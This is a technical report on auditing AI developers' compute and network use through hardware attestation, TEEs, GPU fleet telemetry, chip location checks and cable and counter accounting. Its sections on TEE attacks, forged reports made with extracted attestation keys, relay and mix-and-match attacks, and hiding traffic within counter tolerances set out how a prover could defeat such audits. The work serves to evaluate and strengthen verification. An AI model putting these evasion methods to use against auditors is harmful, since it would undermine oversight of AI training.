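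### An agent that signs its own readings

With TDX, the monitoring protocol could work as follows.

1. The auditor publishes the source code of a small VM image that contains the agent. Both sides compile it and check that they get the same hashes.
2. The prover starts the image as a protected VM on every node, and the processor measures it.
3. The agent generates a pair of keys in protected memory. The private key never leaves that memory.
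4. The auditor sends a nonce. The agent hashes the nonce together with its public key, puts the result in the report's 64-byte field, and requests a signed report. A SHA-512 hash fills the field exactly.
5. The auditor checks the signature, the certificates, the VM's hashes and the 64-byte field. It also checks that debug mode is off, because debugging would let the host look inside the VM. It then records the agent's public key for that node.
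6. Every 15 seconds, the agent adds a reading to its hash chain and signs the new entry. The prover's database stores the entries and forwards them.

The fourth step ties the key to the approved code. Without it, a prover could get a genuine report from the approved agent and then sign made-up readings with a different key.

If the prover's database divides a byte count by 3,000 after the agent signs it, the signature no longer matches and the auditor rejects the entry. Running the agent as an administrator would help the prover if a TPM held the key, but it doesn't help with a TEE because the host's administrators can't access the VM's memory.

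Restarts are easy to notice if the agent keeps its key only in memory, because each restart erases the key and the agent then needs a new key and a new report. Saving the key to disk would be more convenient but less safe, because the prover could restore an old copy of the disk and have the agent continue from an earlier entry. The log would then have two versions, both with valid signatures.

### The agent signs whatever it receives

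A protected VM normally cannot see the node's real network card. The hypervisor gives each VM a virtual card, and the counters on that card cover only the VM's own traffic. An agent alone in its VM would accurately report the few kilobytes it sends to the auditor, even while a training job elsewhere on the node used the real card's full bandwidth.

The agent has to get the node's totals from the host, which belongs to the prover. If an altered driver on the host divides the totals before the agent receives them, the agent signs the reduced count and adds it to the chain. The auditor then sees a false traffic count below the limit, with a valid signature from approved code running in the TEE.

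The prover could instead assign the real network card to the protected VM and run its driver there. The VM's measurements would then include the driver's hash. But the AI workload needs the card too, so it would have to move into the same VM, and a TEE does not protect programs inside a VM from one another. The prover's engineers would have to give up administrator rights in that VM, because those rights would let them tamper with the agent. SEV-SNP partly solves this with four privilege levels inside a VM, so the agent and the driver could run at a higher level than the prover's jobs.

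This arrangement still doesn't protect the card, which counts the bytes and reports them over a connection that the prover can reach. The table shows how far each design protects a reading. The last column assumes that the driver runs in the TEE, the card has attested to its firmware, and the connection between the driver and the card is protected.

| Where someone falsifies the count | Only the agent in a TEE | TEE with an attested card |
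|---|---|---|
| Network card's firmware | Not detected | Hash does not match, if the measurements include the code that counts |
| Driver | Not detected | Hash does not match |
| Host operating system | Not detected | The count no longer passes through it |
| Agent | Hash does not match | Hash does not match |
| Database or report | Signature fails | Signature fails |

### Bringing the network card into the attestation

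The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is a standard way for a device to prove its identity and report its firmware. As with a TPM quote, the verifier sends a nonce and the device returns signed measurements.

NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists SPDM 1.1 support for three generations of network card (ConnectX-7, -8 and -9), the BlueField-3 and the NVLink 6 switch chip. NVIDIA vouches for the devices and supplies the reference values, so others can build their own verifiers. An auditor could therefore check many current network cards without using the prover's software to judge the result.

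The measurements describe the card's software. Those listed in NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* include the firmware version, a hash of the security controller's firmware and a hash of the firmware configuration. An auditor would have to confirm that the full set of measurements covers the code that counts traffic. Even if it does, the card reports the count separately, through the driver, and the host could change it on the way.

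The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) is meant to close that gap. A protected VM first uses SPDM to check a device and set up a session with it. If the VM accepts the device, the two communicate over an encrypted PCIe connection, and the device can read and write the VM's protected memory directly. For the agent, a count from an approved card would then reach an approved driver without the host being able to change it. Direct memory access is also faster, because devices the VM does not trust must exchange data with it through a separate shared area of memory.

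TDISP needs support from the processor, the device and the software between them. Intel calls its version TDX Connect and AMD calls its SEV-TIO, while NVIDIA introduced the feature on its GPUs with the Blackwell generation. Support on network cards is uncertain. TDISP messages travel inside a secured SPDM session, and NVIDIA's *Secure Messages using SPDM* said in December 2025 that such sessions were available on its network devices only "upon request". An auditor can already ask for signed firmware measurements from these cards, but should not assume that a cluster can also protect the counters.

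TDISP also leaves a loophole, because one network card can appear to the server as several virtual cards. A VM that holds only one of them may see only that one's traffic. The auditor needs the total for the physical port, or proof that no one else holds any of the others.

The agent could also run on a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor, memory and operating system. There it could read the port's counters without going through the server's operating system, and sign its readings close to the port. A DPU also has its own roots of trust. According to NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish*, one root of trust on its BlueField DPUs holds measurements of the Arm processor and the network components, and another holds those of the management controller. However, the prover normally administers the DPU too, so the auditor would have to approve its complete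 software image and make sure the prover could not log in and change it.

### NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence

The closest widely used system to this design is Fleet Intelligence, a free NVIDIA service for monitoring large numbers of data center GPUs. NVIDIA announced it in December 2025 as an optional tool for operators who want to find faults and save power. Like the MIRI prototype, it has an open-source agent on each node that reads measurements and sends them to a central service, and it gives the operator a dashboard and reports.

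The agent collects GPU power, temperature, clock speed, utilization and memory use. It also monitors the server's network usage and InfiniBand, according to its documentation (NVIDIA, 2026), and can export data in the Prometheus format that the MIRI prototype used. It uses less than 1% of the processor's time. A developer that already runs the agent could therefore give an auditor GPU readings, and possibly traffic readings, with little extra engineering.

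Fleet Intelligence adds GPU attestation. The agent requests measurements from each GPU, which signs them with a key that traces back to NVIDIA. The agent sends the signed measurements to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which compares them with reference values that NVIDIA generates when it builds the GPU's firmware. The service returns a pass or fail. NVIDIA runs this check daily or on demand.

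The GPU's signature does not cover the other readings. NVIDIA's *Architecture* shows GPU telemetry passing through the driver, a management library and another monitoring program before it reaches the agent. The agent reads network data from the host. All of this software runs on the operator's machine.

| Data | Source | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| GPU identity and firmware | The GPU | Signature from a key in the GPU |
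| Result of the integrity check | NVIDIA's attestation service | NVIDIA compares signed measurements with its own reference values |
| GPU power, temperature and utilization | Driver and monitoring software | Depends on the host |
| Network and InfiniBand usage | Host operating system | Depends on the host |
| Name of the site or group | Operator's settings | Depends on the operator's word |
| Signed inventory report | NVIDIA's service | NVIDIA's signature on the finished file |

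An operator could change the open-source agent to send genuine GPU measurements alongside invented utilization figures. The GPU would still pass its integrity check, because the check covers the GPU's firmware, not the agent.

An operator can download an inventory report of its machines, signed by NVIDIA, and anyone can check the signature with a public key and a free tool. According to NVIDIA, a successful check proves that the service produced the file and that nobody has altered it since. If the operator deleted 50 machines from the file before handing it to an auditor, the check would fail. The report could still give a false impression, because the signature does not show that the operator enrolled every machine or that the agents sent accurate data.

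The report does contain one useful sign of missing machines. According to NVIDIA's *Get inventory report*, it lists when each node enrolled and, where applicable, when it left. A node that leaves and enrolls again keeps its original enrollment time. An auditor could ask, for example, why ten nodes were missing for three weeks in October.

Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, but attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Hopper includes the H100, so many GPUs now in use can send telemetry to the service without any hardware signature. NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* states that the attestation applies to systems that are not in confidential computing mode. As deployed, the service therefore attests GPUs without a TEE around the agent.

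### From fleet management to export compliance

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neocloud" providers outside the United States. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. The stated purpose is to combat smuggling by letting customers verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the US Bureau of Industry and Security. The tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the time, but that total can include Hopper GPUs, which the service does not attest.

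The requirement followed new US rules on remote access to advanced chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that companies now need a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. A sales executive at an NVIDIA partner with a base in Malaysia told Martin that the rules were another hurdle for honest customers, but that his company would install the tool if it helped them get approval. An optional product had become close to a condition of doing business, and a monitoring scheme for compute use might spread in the same way.

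NVIDIA's claim to identify chips is better supported than its claim to locate them, at least for the chips that the service can attest. Each GPU signs with its own key, so an operator cannot easily pass off one chip as another. NVIDIA said in its 2025 announcement that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, and its 2026 announcement does not explain how the tool locates a chip. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses server telemetry and communications latency.

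The dashboard's site labels are weaker evidence. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* defines a "compute zone" as a group of machines in similar locations, such as one data center or country. In the current version, according to NVIDIA's *Inventory*, the operator supplies the zone's name when enrolling a machine, and the agent sends that name to the service. A smuggler could therefore enroll a server in Shenzhen under the name "Singapore".

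Latency gives firmer evidence of a chip's location because signal speed has a physical limit. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a nonce and receives the signed answer 4 milliseconds later, the signal had at most 2 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is within about 400 km. An operator can delay the answer, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot make the answer arrive sooner. The chip itself has to sign, because otherwise any computer near the server could answer in its place.

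*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, compares such methods for export enforcement on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, who wrote it, favor a centralized system of timed messages, with physical inspections to follow up leads. They consider this more robust than inventory management tools or video inspections. They also want a certified third party to run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. NVIDIA, which runs Fleet Intelligence, would not qualify because it sells the chips.

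CSET expects location verification to produce leads and make smuggling harder, at a feasible but significant price. It also warns that the method's serious shortcomings have received too little attention. Even a perfect location check would not show an auditor what a chip is used for, because a chip can train a prohibited model without leaving its licensed data center in Singapore.

### Attesting the code and the training compute

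A TEE could also attest to the AI workload itself, which would be more informative than attesting to the traffic it causes. Suppose an auditor approves an inference program that can load a model but cannot change its weights. The prover runs it in a protected VM with a protected GPU. When the program loads a model, it hashes the weights and records the hash in one of the VM's registers. The attestation report would then show which program ran and which model it served.

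This evidence avoids much of the difficulty with network counters because the important facts are established inside the TEE. The program computes the hash itself, and the GPU is an attested device with an encrypted connection to the VM. A developer could also keep its model secret and reveal only the hash. However, it would need approval for each new version of its inference program, which engineering teams may change every day. It could also still generate attempts for reinforcement learning on these chips and compute the updates elsewhere.

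A training program could measure its own computation in a similar way. After each step, it would sign the number of tokens processed, and the auditor would apply the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. By this estimate, training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes 4.8 × 10²² operations. Under MIRI's proposed agreement, the developer would have to declare this run, but it is well below the limit of 10²⁴ operations.

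The auditor would also have to account for the time when no approved program was running. A node with eight GPUs has 192 GPU-hours in a day. If the signed records cover 180 of them, the remaining 12 are enough for about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, at 400 trillion a second per GPU. That is negligible for one node on one day, but over 90 days 1,000 such nodes could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, more than the prohibited amount.

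Parts of this are already commercially available. Intel's attestation service can check a TDX VM and its NVIDIA GPUs together, and Intel lists the H100 and B200 as supported. Intel's sample result for a GPU includes the GPU's model, its firmware and driver versions, whether debugging is off, and whether the measurements matched. It doesn't record what work the GPU did, so the program inside the VM would have to supply that.

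One request covers at most eight GPUs. A training run on 16,384 GPUs, like the one for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, would need 2,048 requests, and the auditor would have to work out whether the results covered one complete cluster. Intel's service also relies on NVIDIA's to check the GPUs. If NVIDIA's service is slow or unavailable, Intel issues no result, and the auditor's nonce may expire in the meantime. A local verifier reduces this dependence but still needs NVIDIA's reference values and certificate status.

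The CENSUS tests illustrate how new the technology is. In early 2025, Google offered protected VMs with H100s only in a private preview. CENSUS found that the basic attestation worked as expected, but objected to firmware that outsiders could not verify and to the concentration of trust in the vendors. O'Gara and colleagues include the amount of training compute among the things that hardware might report, but they still treat the implementation as a research problem.

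## Does hardware attestation hold when the prover owns the machines?

Current hardware attestation does not hold against a prover willing to open its own servers. Since late 2024, researchers have broken the main server TEEs from Intel and AMD with equipment costing less than $1,000. The vendors plan few fixes because they designed these TEEs for machines in a building guarded by someone trustworthy, but in an audit of compute use, the party under suspicion owns the building.

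### Built to protect the customer

Confidential computing, the business use of TEEs, was developed for customers who rent servers. A bank that runs its software in a cloud, for example, wants assurance that the cloud company's staff cannot read its data. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that a TEE separates three roles: one company runs the chip, another secures it, and the customer controls the data. These roles are assigned differently in an audit where the prover owns the machines.

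| Role | Renting a cloud server | Auditing a developer's own cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Houses and maintains the machine | Cloud company | Prover |
| Owns the data and most of the software | Customer | Prover |
| Relies on the attestation | Customer | Auditor |
| Could gain from a false attestation | Cloud company, at great risk to its business | Prover |

The vendors' threat model fits the middle column. According to *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025), Intel and AMD assume that an attacker may control all the software on the host. Memory encryption also protects against passive physical attacks, such as analysing memory chips offline. But both companies explicitly exclude active tampering with the hardware of a running machine. This gap is tolerable when a cloud company runs the machines, because it could lose far more than it gained by attacking its own customers.

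Some blockchain projects that rely on TEEs let anyone join with their own hardware if the machine passes attestation, so the operator has both physical access and a motive to cheat. One such project, BuilderNet, handles millions of dollars a month for users of the Ethereum blockchain. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed in *TEE.fail* that a dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection. A developer that attests to its own cluster would be in much the same position.

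### What researchers broke between 2024 and 2026

The BadRAM attack (December 2024) defeated AMD's SEV-SNP. Its discoverers said they needed less than $10 of equipment to fake attestation reports and put backdoors into protected VMs (ITPro, *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*). The attacker needs physical access, administrator rights on a machine with unsuitable memory modules, or control over firmware updates. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* rated the flaw as medium severity and announced a firmware fix. Attestation reports now show whether a machine has passed the fix's new check since its last restart, so an auditor can reject any machine that has not.

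**Battering RAM** (September 2025), an attack found by researchers at KU Leuven and in Birmingham, showed that the underlying weakness remained. It works on both Intel and AMD servers, and the researchers' device cost less than 50 euros. The attack requires limited access to the server's motherboard and, according to KU Leuven, leaves no trace. Intel (2025) acknowledged that the attack gave the researchers arbitrary read and write access to SGX-protected memory. Intel considered it out of scope, but recommended an optional integrity mode on newer processors as additional protection. AMD ruled out any mitigation because the attack fell outside its published threat model (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, 2025).

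The WireTap attack (2025) broke SGX attestation. Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue used physical access and less than $1,000 worth of second-hand electronics to extract a fully trusted machine's attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Intel replied that this attack, too, was out of scope.

**TEE.fail** (October 2025) extended that work to newer servers, again for less than $1,000. Earlier research had estimated that such equipment cost around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, which breaks both SGX and TDX, and took signing keys from a protected VM on AMD's Zen 5 processors. They also passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation with evidence from a different computer, while their own workload ran without any TEE protection. Intel did not change its position in its response,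 *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD also considers the attack out of scope.

Physical security would not have stopped the most recent of these attacks. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting the root seed for attestation keys from AMD's EPYC Milan processors using software alone. Milan is an older generation, but many servers stay in use for years.

These results contradict the claim that hardware enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access. The claim still circulates in guidance for AI developers. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats it from Vaultody, a company that safeguards digital assets.

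A quick fix is unlikely, because the physical attacks exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update could not fix existing chips. The older design in Intel's consumer chips was more resistant, but it protected only 512 MB of memory, while the server design had to handle up to 1 TB. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, notes that Intel dropped the older design partly because it was slow, and considers it unrealistic as of 2026 to wait for a robust hardware fix.

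### What a stolen key does to the traffic report

If the auditor's agent runs in a TDX-protected VM on every node and the prover has extracted one node's attestation key, the prover can forge that node's report. It copies in the approved hashes, adds the auditor's nonce and the public half of a signing key of its own, and signs the report with the extracted key. The signature, certificates and hashes all match what the auditor expects. The prover can then use its own signing key to sign an invented reading of 10 kB/s every 15 seconds while the node trains a model at full speed.

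The auditor could detect one stolen key being used for several nodes, because Intel's certificates include an identifier unique to each processor and those nodes would all report the same one. The prover would therefore need a separate key for each node it wanted to fake. At WireTap's 45 minutes per key, 1,000 nodes would take 750 hours, or about a month of continuous work with one device. That would be a large project for a few dissatisfied engineers, but a small one for a company that installs thousands of servers a month.

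Sakurai points out that attestation keys change whenever the vendor updates the firmware in the trusted part of the system, so an auditor could shorten the life of a stolen key by insisting on prompt updates. This may not help if a chip's root seed has leaked, because the owner could presumably derive the new keys from it.

A prover who can write to protected memory could also alter the genuine agent while it runs, without stealing a key. Preventing this was the main advantage of a TEE over a TPM.

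### A genuine report from the wrong machine

A prover can sometimes cheat without breaking any chip. An attestation identifies the code and the processor, but doesn't show where the processor is or what surrounds it. In a relay attack, the machine being audited passes the auditor's request to another machine and returns that machine's genuine answer.

A prover could have 50 training nodes and, in the next room, 50 ordinary servers that run the approved agent and have almost no traffic. When the auditor sends a nonce to training node 12, the node forwards it to server 12, which returns a valid report. The nonce shows only that the report is recent. Separate keys don't help either, because the auditor sees the 50 distinct processors it expects and cannot tell that they are not connected to the training GPUs.

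An auditor who also requested GPU attestation would catch the simplest version, since the ordinary servers have no GPUs. But the prover might combine a processor's report from one machine with a GPU's report from another, as Chuang and colleagues did after forging the processor's report. Rezabek and colleagues call a similar combination of TEE and TPM evidence a "mix-and-match" attack. The auditor therefore needs evidence that ties the components of a node to one another and the node to a known place.

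### Tying the TEE to the host's TPM

Rezabek and colleagues published a defence in October 2025 called Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA). It combines the TEE's report with evidence from a TPM in the same server, for which the cloud company issues a certificate. In the stronger of its two versions, a customer rents a whole physical server and runs a protected VM on it:

1. As the server starts, an Intel feature called Trusted Execution Technology (TXT) measures the firmware, the host's kernel and the program that provides a virtual TPM. The results go into registers 17 and 18 of the physical TPM.
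2. The virtual TPM's signing key works only while the registers hold those values.
3. The protected VM puts a hash of that key's public half into its own TDX report.
4. The verifier requests the TDX report and a quote from the virtual TPM. It checks that the key matches the hash and that both records of the VM's startup agree.
5. The verifier follows the certificates back to the physical TPM, which the cloud company has certified as part of its own data center.

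The fourth step works because the TPM and TDX record many of the same events. TPM register 0 corresponds to TDX's hash of the VM's initial firmware, and registers 2 to 5 correspond to a TDX register that covers the kernel and its startup settings. If a prover ran the VM on its own premises and forwarded the TPM requests to a server in the cloud, the two sets of records should not match. Rezabek and colleagues formally proved that DCEA resists such relays under their assumptions, and they built a prototype on Google's cloud. AMD's SEV-SNP cannot yet support the method because it records only what the VM contained at launch.

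In the weaker version, the cloud company manages the host and runs the virtual TPM, so the verifier also has to trust the company to run it honestly.

Both versions require trust in several parties. Intel must have issued genuine keys and built processors that isolate VMs correctly, and the TPM's maker must have an uncompromised supply chain. The cloud company must guard its buildings, certify only TPMs that are inside them, and receive servers that nobody has tampered with in transit. Adding a TPM also adds its weaknesses. Sakurai cites TPM-Fail, an attack from 2020 that undermined TPM attestation without physical access.

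Rezabek and colleagues trust the cloud company because they consider it a disinterested third party with a reputation to lose. This reasoning could suit an audit of a developer that rents its chips, provided that the cloud company has no stake in the developer's success. Google, for instance, rents out servers but also develops frontier models. A developer that owns its data center would be certifying its own TPMs, so the auditor would again be relying on the developer's word.

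### Lists of approved chips

Sakurai's TEE Anchor is a simpler answer to the relay problem. An organisation signs a certificate recording the permanent identifier of each processor it owns. A verifier compares the identifier in the attestation report with the one in the certificate, so a report relayed from an unlisted machine fails. The comparison adds about 5 milliseconds to the check. It works even against an attacker with a stolen key, because the vendor's certificates tie each key to one processor.

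Intel has proposed a similar scheme for its own processors, while AMD offers cloud companies a key that shows which company a machine belongs to. Sakurai's version covers Intel, AMD and Arm, though the Arm tests used an emulator because no production hardware was available. It explicitly does not try to protect against attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines. A certificate showing that a processor belongs to the developer is therefore of little use to an auditor who suspects the developer.

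The scheme would be more useful if the auditor signed the certificates. Inspectors could visit the site, record the identifier of each processor in each training node, and reject reports from any other processor. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of organisations that uses TEEs, maintains a similar shared register. Members may witness a machine's location in person, and a majority must approve each addition. Sakurai considers this costly compared with TEE Anchor, but an auditor who distrusts the owner needs checks that are independent of the owner.

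The prover could still move a certified processor from a training node to an idle server after the visit, and it would continue to produce acceptable reports there. The auditor would have to repeat the visits or seal the machines.

### Who stands behind the signature?

Even if the server is perfectly guarded, the auditor must still trust the processor vendor. Rezabek and colleagues treat the vendor's keys as a single root of trust. They do not try to protect against a backdoor in the vendor's microcode, or against a vendor that certifies false signing keys, a risk that CENSUS raised about Intel.

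Few vendors would do this for a customer, but their own government could pressure them to, perhaps in secret. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, which develop most of the attestation technology used in AI data centers, are American. A Chinese auditor who checked an American developer would be relying on American companies to expose a violation that the American government might have approved. An American auditor would have the same problem with a Chinese developer that used Chinese chips.

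The certificate service creates a different kind of dependence, because a vendor, or a government that gives it orders, could revoke the certificates of an honest prover's chips, and the chips would then fail every check. Vendors can also be too slow to revoke a compromised machine's certificate. Sakurai notes that whoever discovers the compromise has to report it to the vendor and wait, and the machine may go on passing attestation in the meantime.

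Outside experts have trouble checking what the vendors have built. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of NVIDIA's confidential computing for GPUs, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The researchers had to reconstruct how its parts fit together before they could assess its security. A domestic auditor may accept this, as banks and hospitals do when they use the same products, but a rival state has much less reason to.

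### Can two rival states trust the same chip?

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, Cankaya recommends that researchers give very low priority to general-purpose processors or AI chips that two rival states could both trust. His main precedent is arms control, where three decades of work on shared electronic equipment for nuclear inspections have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. He proposes instead that each side use devices it trusts and cross-check the results.

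A chip can be compromised before it is installed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* lists some of the threats, drawing on 2026 survey work by Ilhan and colleagues. A chip designer might buy a ready-made circuit block that contains a hidden function. A factory might alter the trace chemicals in a few transistors, which changes their behavior but not their visible layout. Someone might also replace the piece of silicon inside the finished package. No software update can repair any of these after the chip is installed. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a survey from Oxford, reviews the available countermeasures and concludes that no single technique gives sufficient protection.

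The Oxford survey is more hopeful about combining methods. It proposes several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for the chips whose compromise would do the most damage. Neutral authorities would verify the hardware, and manufacturers would share data in ways that protect their secrets. This is meant to make trust in hardware measurable, even between geopolitical competitors.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes a new device for this purpose, called a flexHEG. It puts the AI chip, its memory and a second "guarantee processor" inside a sealed enclosure. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can sign claims about them. The guarantee processor could count traffic inside the enclosure, so a false driver or network card would no longer affect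 the count. Several devices could also combine their records to show that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the exact amount of computation.

The enclosure is meant to counter physical attacks. If someone tried to open it, a separate circuit would erase the secrets on both processors, including the key that signs the claims. The device could then no longer attest to anything. In a stricter version, the circuit would also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The circuit would have no connection to the guarantee processor, so nobody could trigger it remotely and destroy a rival's data center.

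Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source and the supply chain to be monitored to every party's satisfaction. They also want the enclosure to withstand tampering by states, a much higher standard than current TEEs were designed to meet. They are confident that some version is feasible, but expect that early versions may have to compromise on security.

Petrie and colleagues disagree with Cankaya partly about time. He wants equipment that can be added to existing data centers within weeks or months, while new AI chips take years to reach the market. More fundamentally, they disagree about proof. Both sides can check a published chip design for flaws, but they still have to establish that each finished chip matches it. Petrie and colleagues rely on joint monitoring of production, which Cankaya doubts could satisfy a rival with the resources of a state. The Oxford survey supports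 his doubts about any single method, but leaves open whether several together would be enough.

Cankaya is also skeptical about enclosures. He thinks seals and cameras help, but that full protection against a highly capable adversary is unlikely soon and may never be possible. His own system would also need continuous physical monitoring by cameras, sensors or guards.

*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes a less ambitious approach that would extend what data centers already have. It would combine the attestations of individual components with tamper-evident security cameras and access controls that outsiders can verify. A tamper-evident device makes an intrusion visible afterwards, even if it doesn't prevent it. The auditor could then check whether anyone opened node 12 between two attestations. Aarne says that much of the technology exists,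 but that regulators cannot require it, and states cannot make agreements about it, until there are precise standards.

### An ordinary company, a determined one and a state

For an ordinary company, hardware attestation is worth having despite the attacks. Without it, one administrator could falsify the traffic report by editing a line of code, and the company could later call it a bug. Falsifying an attested report requires someone to obtain special equipment, open many servers and use stolen keys. More people would have to know, and nobody could plausibly call it an accident. Attestation therefore raises the chance of detection and the likely penalty, and deterrence depends on both. The auditor should still require current firmware and reject processors with known software attacks, such as EPYC Milan.

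A company can have its engineers repeat published research, and the equipment costs almost nothing compared with a large training run. If the company also controls the building, a valid attestation adds little to its own word. Physical checks by someone else can restore much of the attestation's value. Suppose inspectors seal 10,000 nodes before the company has had a chance to tamper with them, and the company later breaks 1,000 of the seals to hide a training run. If inspectors examine 30 nodes at random, they have about a 96% chance of finding at least one broken seal. If the company needed to break only ten seals, the chance would fall to about 3%. The company could also rent machines from a cloud company with no interest in the outcome, so that the prover doesn't control the hardware.

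A state can do everything a determined company can, and may also be able to coerce a chip vendor, intercept servers during delivery or forge a seal. Attestation by today's commercial chips therefore gives a rival state very little assurance. It could still help reveal mistakes or unauthorised conduct by companies that the state is trying to control. To detect deliberate violations by the government, the rival would need either measurements from its own equipment or flexHEG-like devices that both sides had watched being made. Such devices do not yet exist.

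## How can the auditor know that no link is left out?

Device attestation helps much less with the coverage claim than with the integrity claim. An undeclared cable has no key and sends no report, so an auditor who receives valid signatures for 212 links can't tell from them whether there is a 213th. The auditor has to search the building, purchase records and readings from neighbouring devices for undeclared links, or show that the chips had no time left to use any such link.

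### What an agent on the node can see

An AI data center has several networks, and data can also leave a node without using any of them.

| Link | What it normally carries | Can an agent on the node count the traffic? |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-up fabric, such as NVLink | Data between GPUs in one server or rack | Yes, from counters in the GPUs |
| Scale-out network, such as InfiniBand | Data between racks, including gradients | Yes, if it reads the right counters |
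| Storage network | Training data and saved weights | Yes, if it also reads the storage card |
| Front-end network | Customers' requests and the replies | Yes |
| Management network | Administrators' commands | Usually not |
| PCIe | Data between the processor, GPUs and cards in a server | Partly, depending on which devices have counters |
| Wireless | Normally nothing | Only if the operating system recognises the adapter |
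| Removable media | Normally nothing | Only as disk activity, not as network traffic |

A server normally has a small separate controller that lets administrators restart the machine after a crash. This controller has its own processor and connects to the management network through its own port. The agent runs on the main operating system and usually can't read that port's counters, so the management network is hard to monitor.

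Nvidia's H100 already counts its NVLink and PCIe traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes such counters as the weakest option against a dishonest owner, because they are accessible through firmware and were designed for debugging.

Removable media are easy to overlook, but one portable drive can hold the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model, which take up 810 GB. Carrying that drive across the room once a day moves an average of 9.4 MB a second, over nine times the prototype's limit.

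### Leaving fewer links to check

The auditor's task is easier if few cables cross the boundary around each group of chips. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) suggests drawing the boundary around a pod, for example eight racks with 72 GPUs each. Serving customers takes only a few gigabits a second, even at thousands of tokens a second per GPU. A handful of monitored cables could carry that traffic, so the prover could remove every other optical link out of the pod. An inspector can then check that the other sockets are empty, which is much simpler than checking that a busy cable's counter is accurate.

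*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* similarly proposes replacing the cables between racks, which carry about 400 GB a second, with connections that carry about 100 MB a second. It describes this as more practical than restricting the dense copper backplane that joins the GPUs inside a rack.

A large boundary also lets the prover do more training inside it. At 400 trillion useful operations a second per GPU, the 576 GPUs in such a pod would reach 10²⁴ operations, the limit in MIRI's proposed agreement, in about 50 days. With a boundary around each rack instead, this would take eight times as long, but more cables would cross the boundaries. Many operators process prompts on one pod and generate the replies on another, with heavy traffic between the two. They would have to keep both stages inside one boundary.

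### Records and port counts

Every cable has two ends, so arithmetic can show that a list of links is incomplete. In a cluster with 50 nodes and 212 declared links, the cables have 424 ends. If each node has four cables to switches, those account for 200 of the links, and the other 12 might connect the switches to one another.

Each end of an optical cable usually needs a transceiver, a small module that converts electrical signals to light. If the invoices show 500 transceivers, 76 are unexplained, enough for 38 more cables. Some will be spares, which the auditor can ask to see. If the server maker's records show that each node shipped with six network ports, 100 ports should be empty, and an inspector can check that they are.

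Records from suppliers are better evidence than the prover's own copies. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that inspectors spot-check sales data instead of reviewing complete records.

Baker and colleagues also recommend that inspectors check a data center's design and visit during construction, as nuclear inspectors do at the facilities they oversee. These visits could rule out hidden rooms and would let inspectors see cable routes before floors and walls cover them.

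### Comparing the counters at both ends

The auditor can check that the counters at both ends of each cable agree. The auditor can also compare the total bytes entering and leaving a switch, which should be nearly equal because a switch passes data on almost immediately. The invented readings below cover one hour and are in megabytes.

| Cable between the switch and | Into the switch, counted at the far end | Into the switch, counted by the switch | Out of the switch, counted by the switch | Out of the switch, counted at the far end |
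|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node 11 | 36 | 36 | 40 | 40 |
| Node 12 | 36 | 7,236 | 38 | 38 |
| Node 13 | 30 | 30 | 29 | 29 |
| Outside line | 107 | 107 | 102 | 102 |
| **Total** | **209** | **7,409** | **209** | **209** |

Node 12's counter shows 36 MB sent, which looks like ordinary text inference, but the switch counted 7,236 MB arriving on the same cable. At least one of the two counters is wrong. The switch also received 7,200 MB more than it sent out through the listed ports. The missing data, an average of 2 MB a second, probably left through a port that the prover didn't list.

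Real readings never match exactly, because switches drop some packets and copy others to several ports, and devices read their counters at slightly different moments. The auditor therefore has to tolerate small differences, which a prover can exploit. When a node loads a 140 GB model, a 1% tolerance would leave room for 1.4 GB of hidden traffic, most of the prototype's hourly allowance.

Attested firmware in switches and network cards makes it harder to alter both counters together. If that firmware also signs a list of every port with a live signal, the prover can't simply leave a port out of the report.

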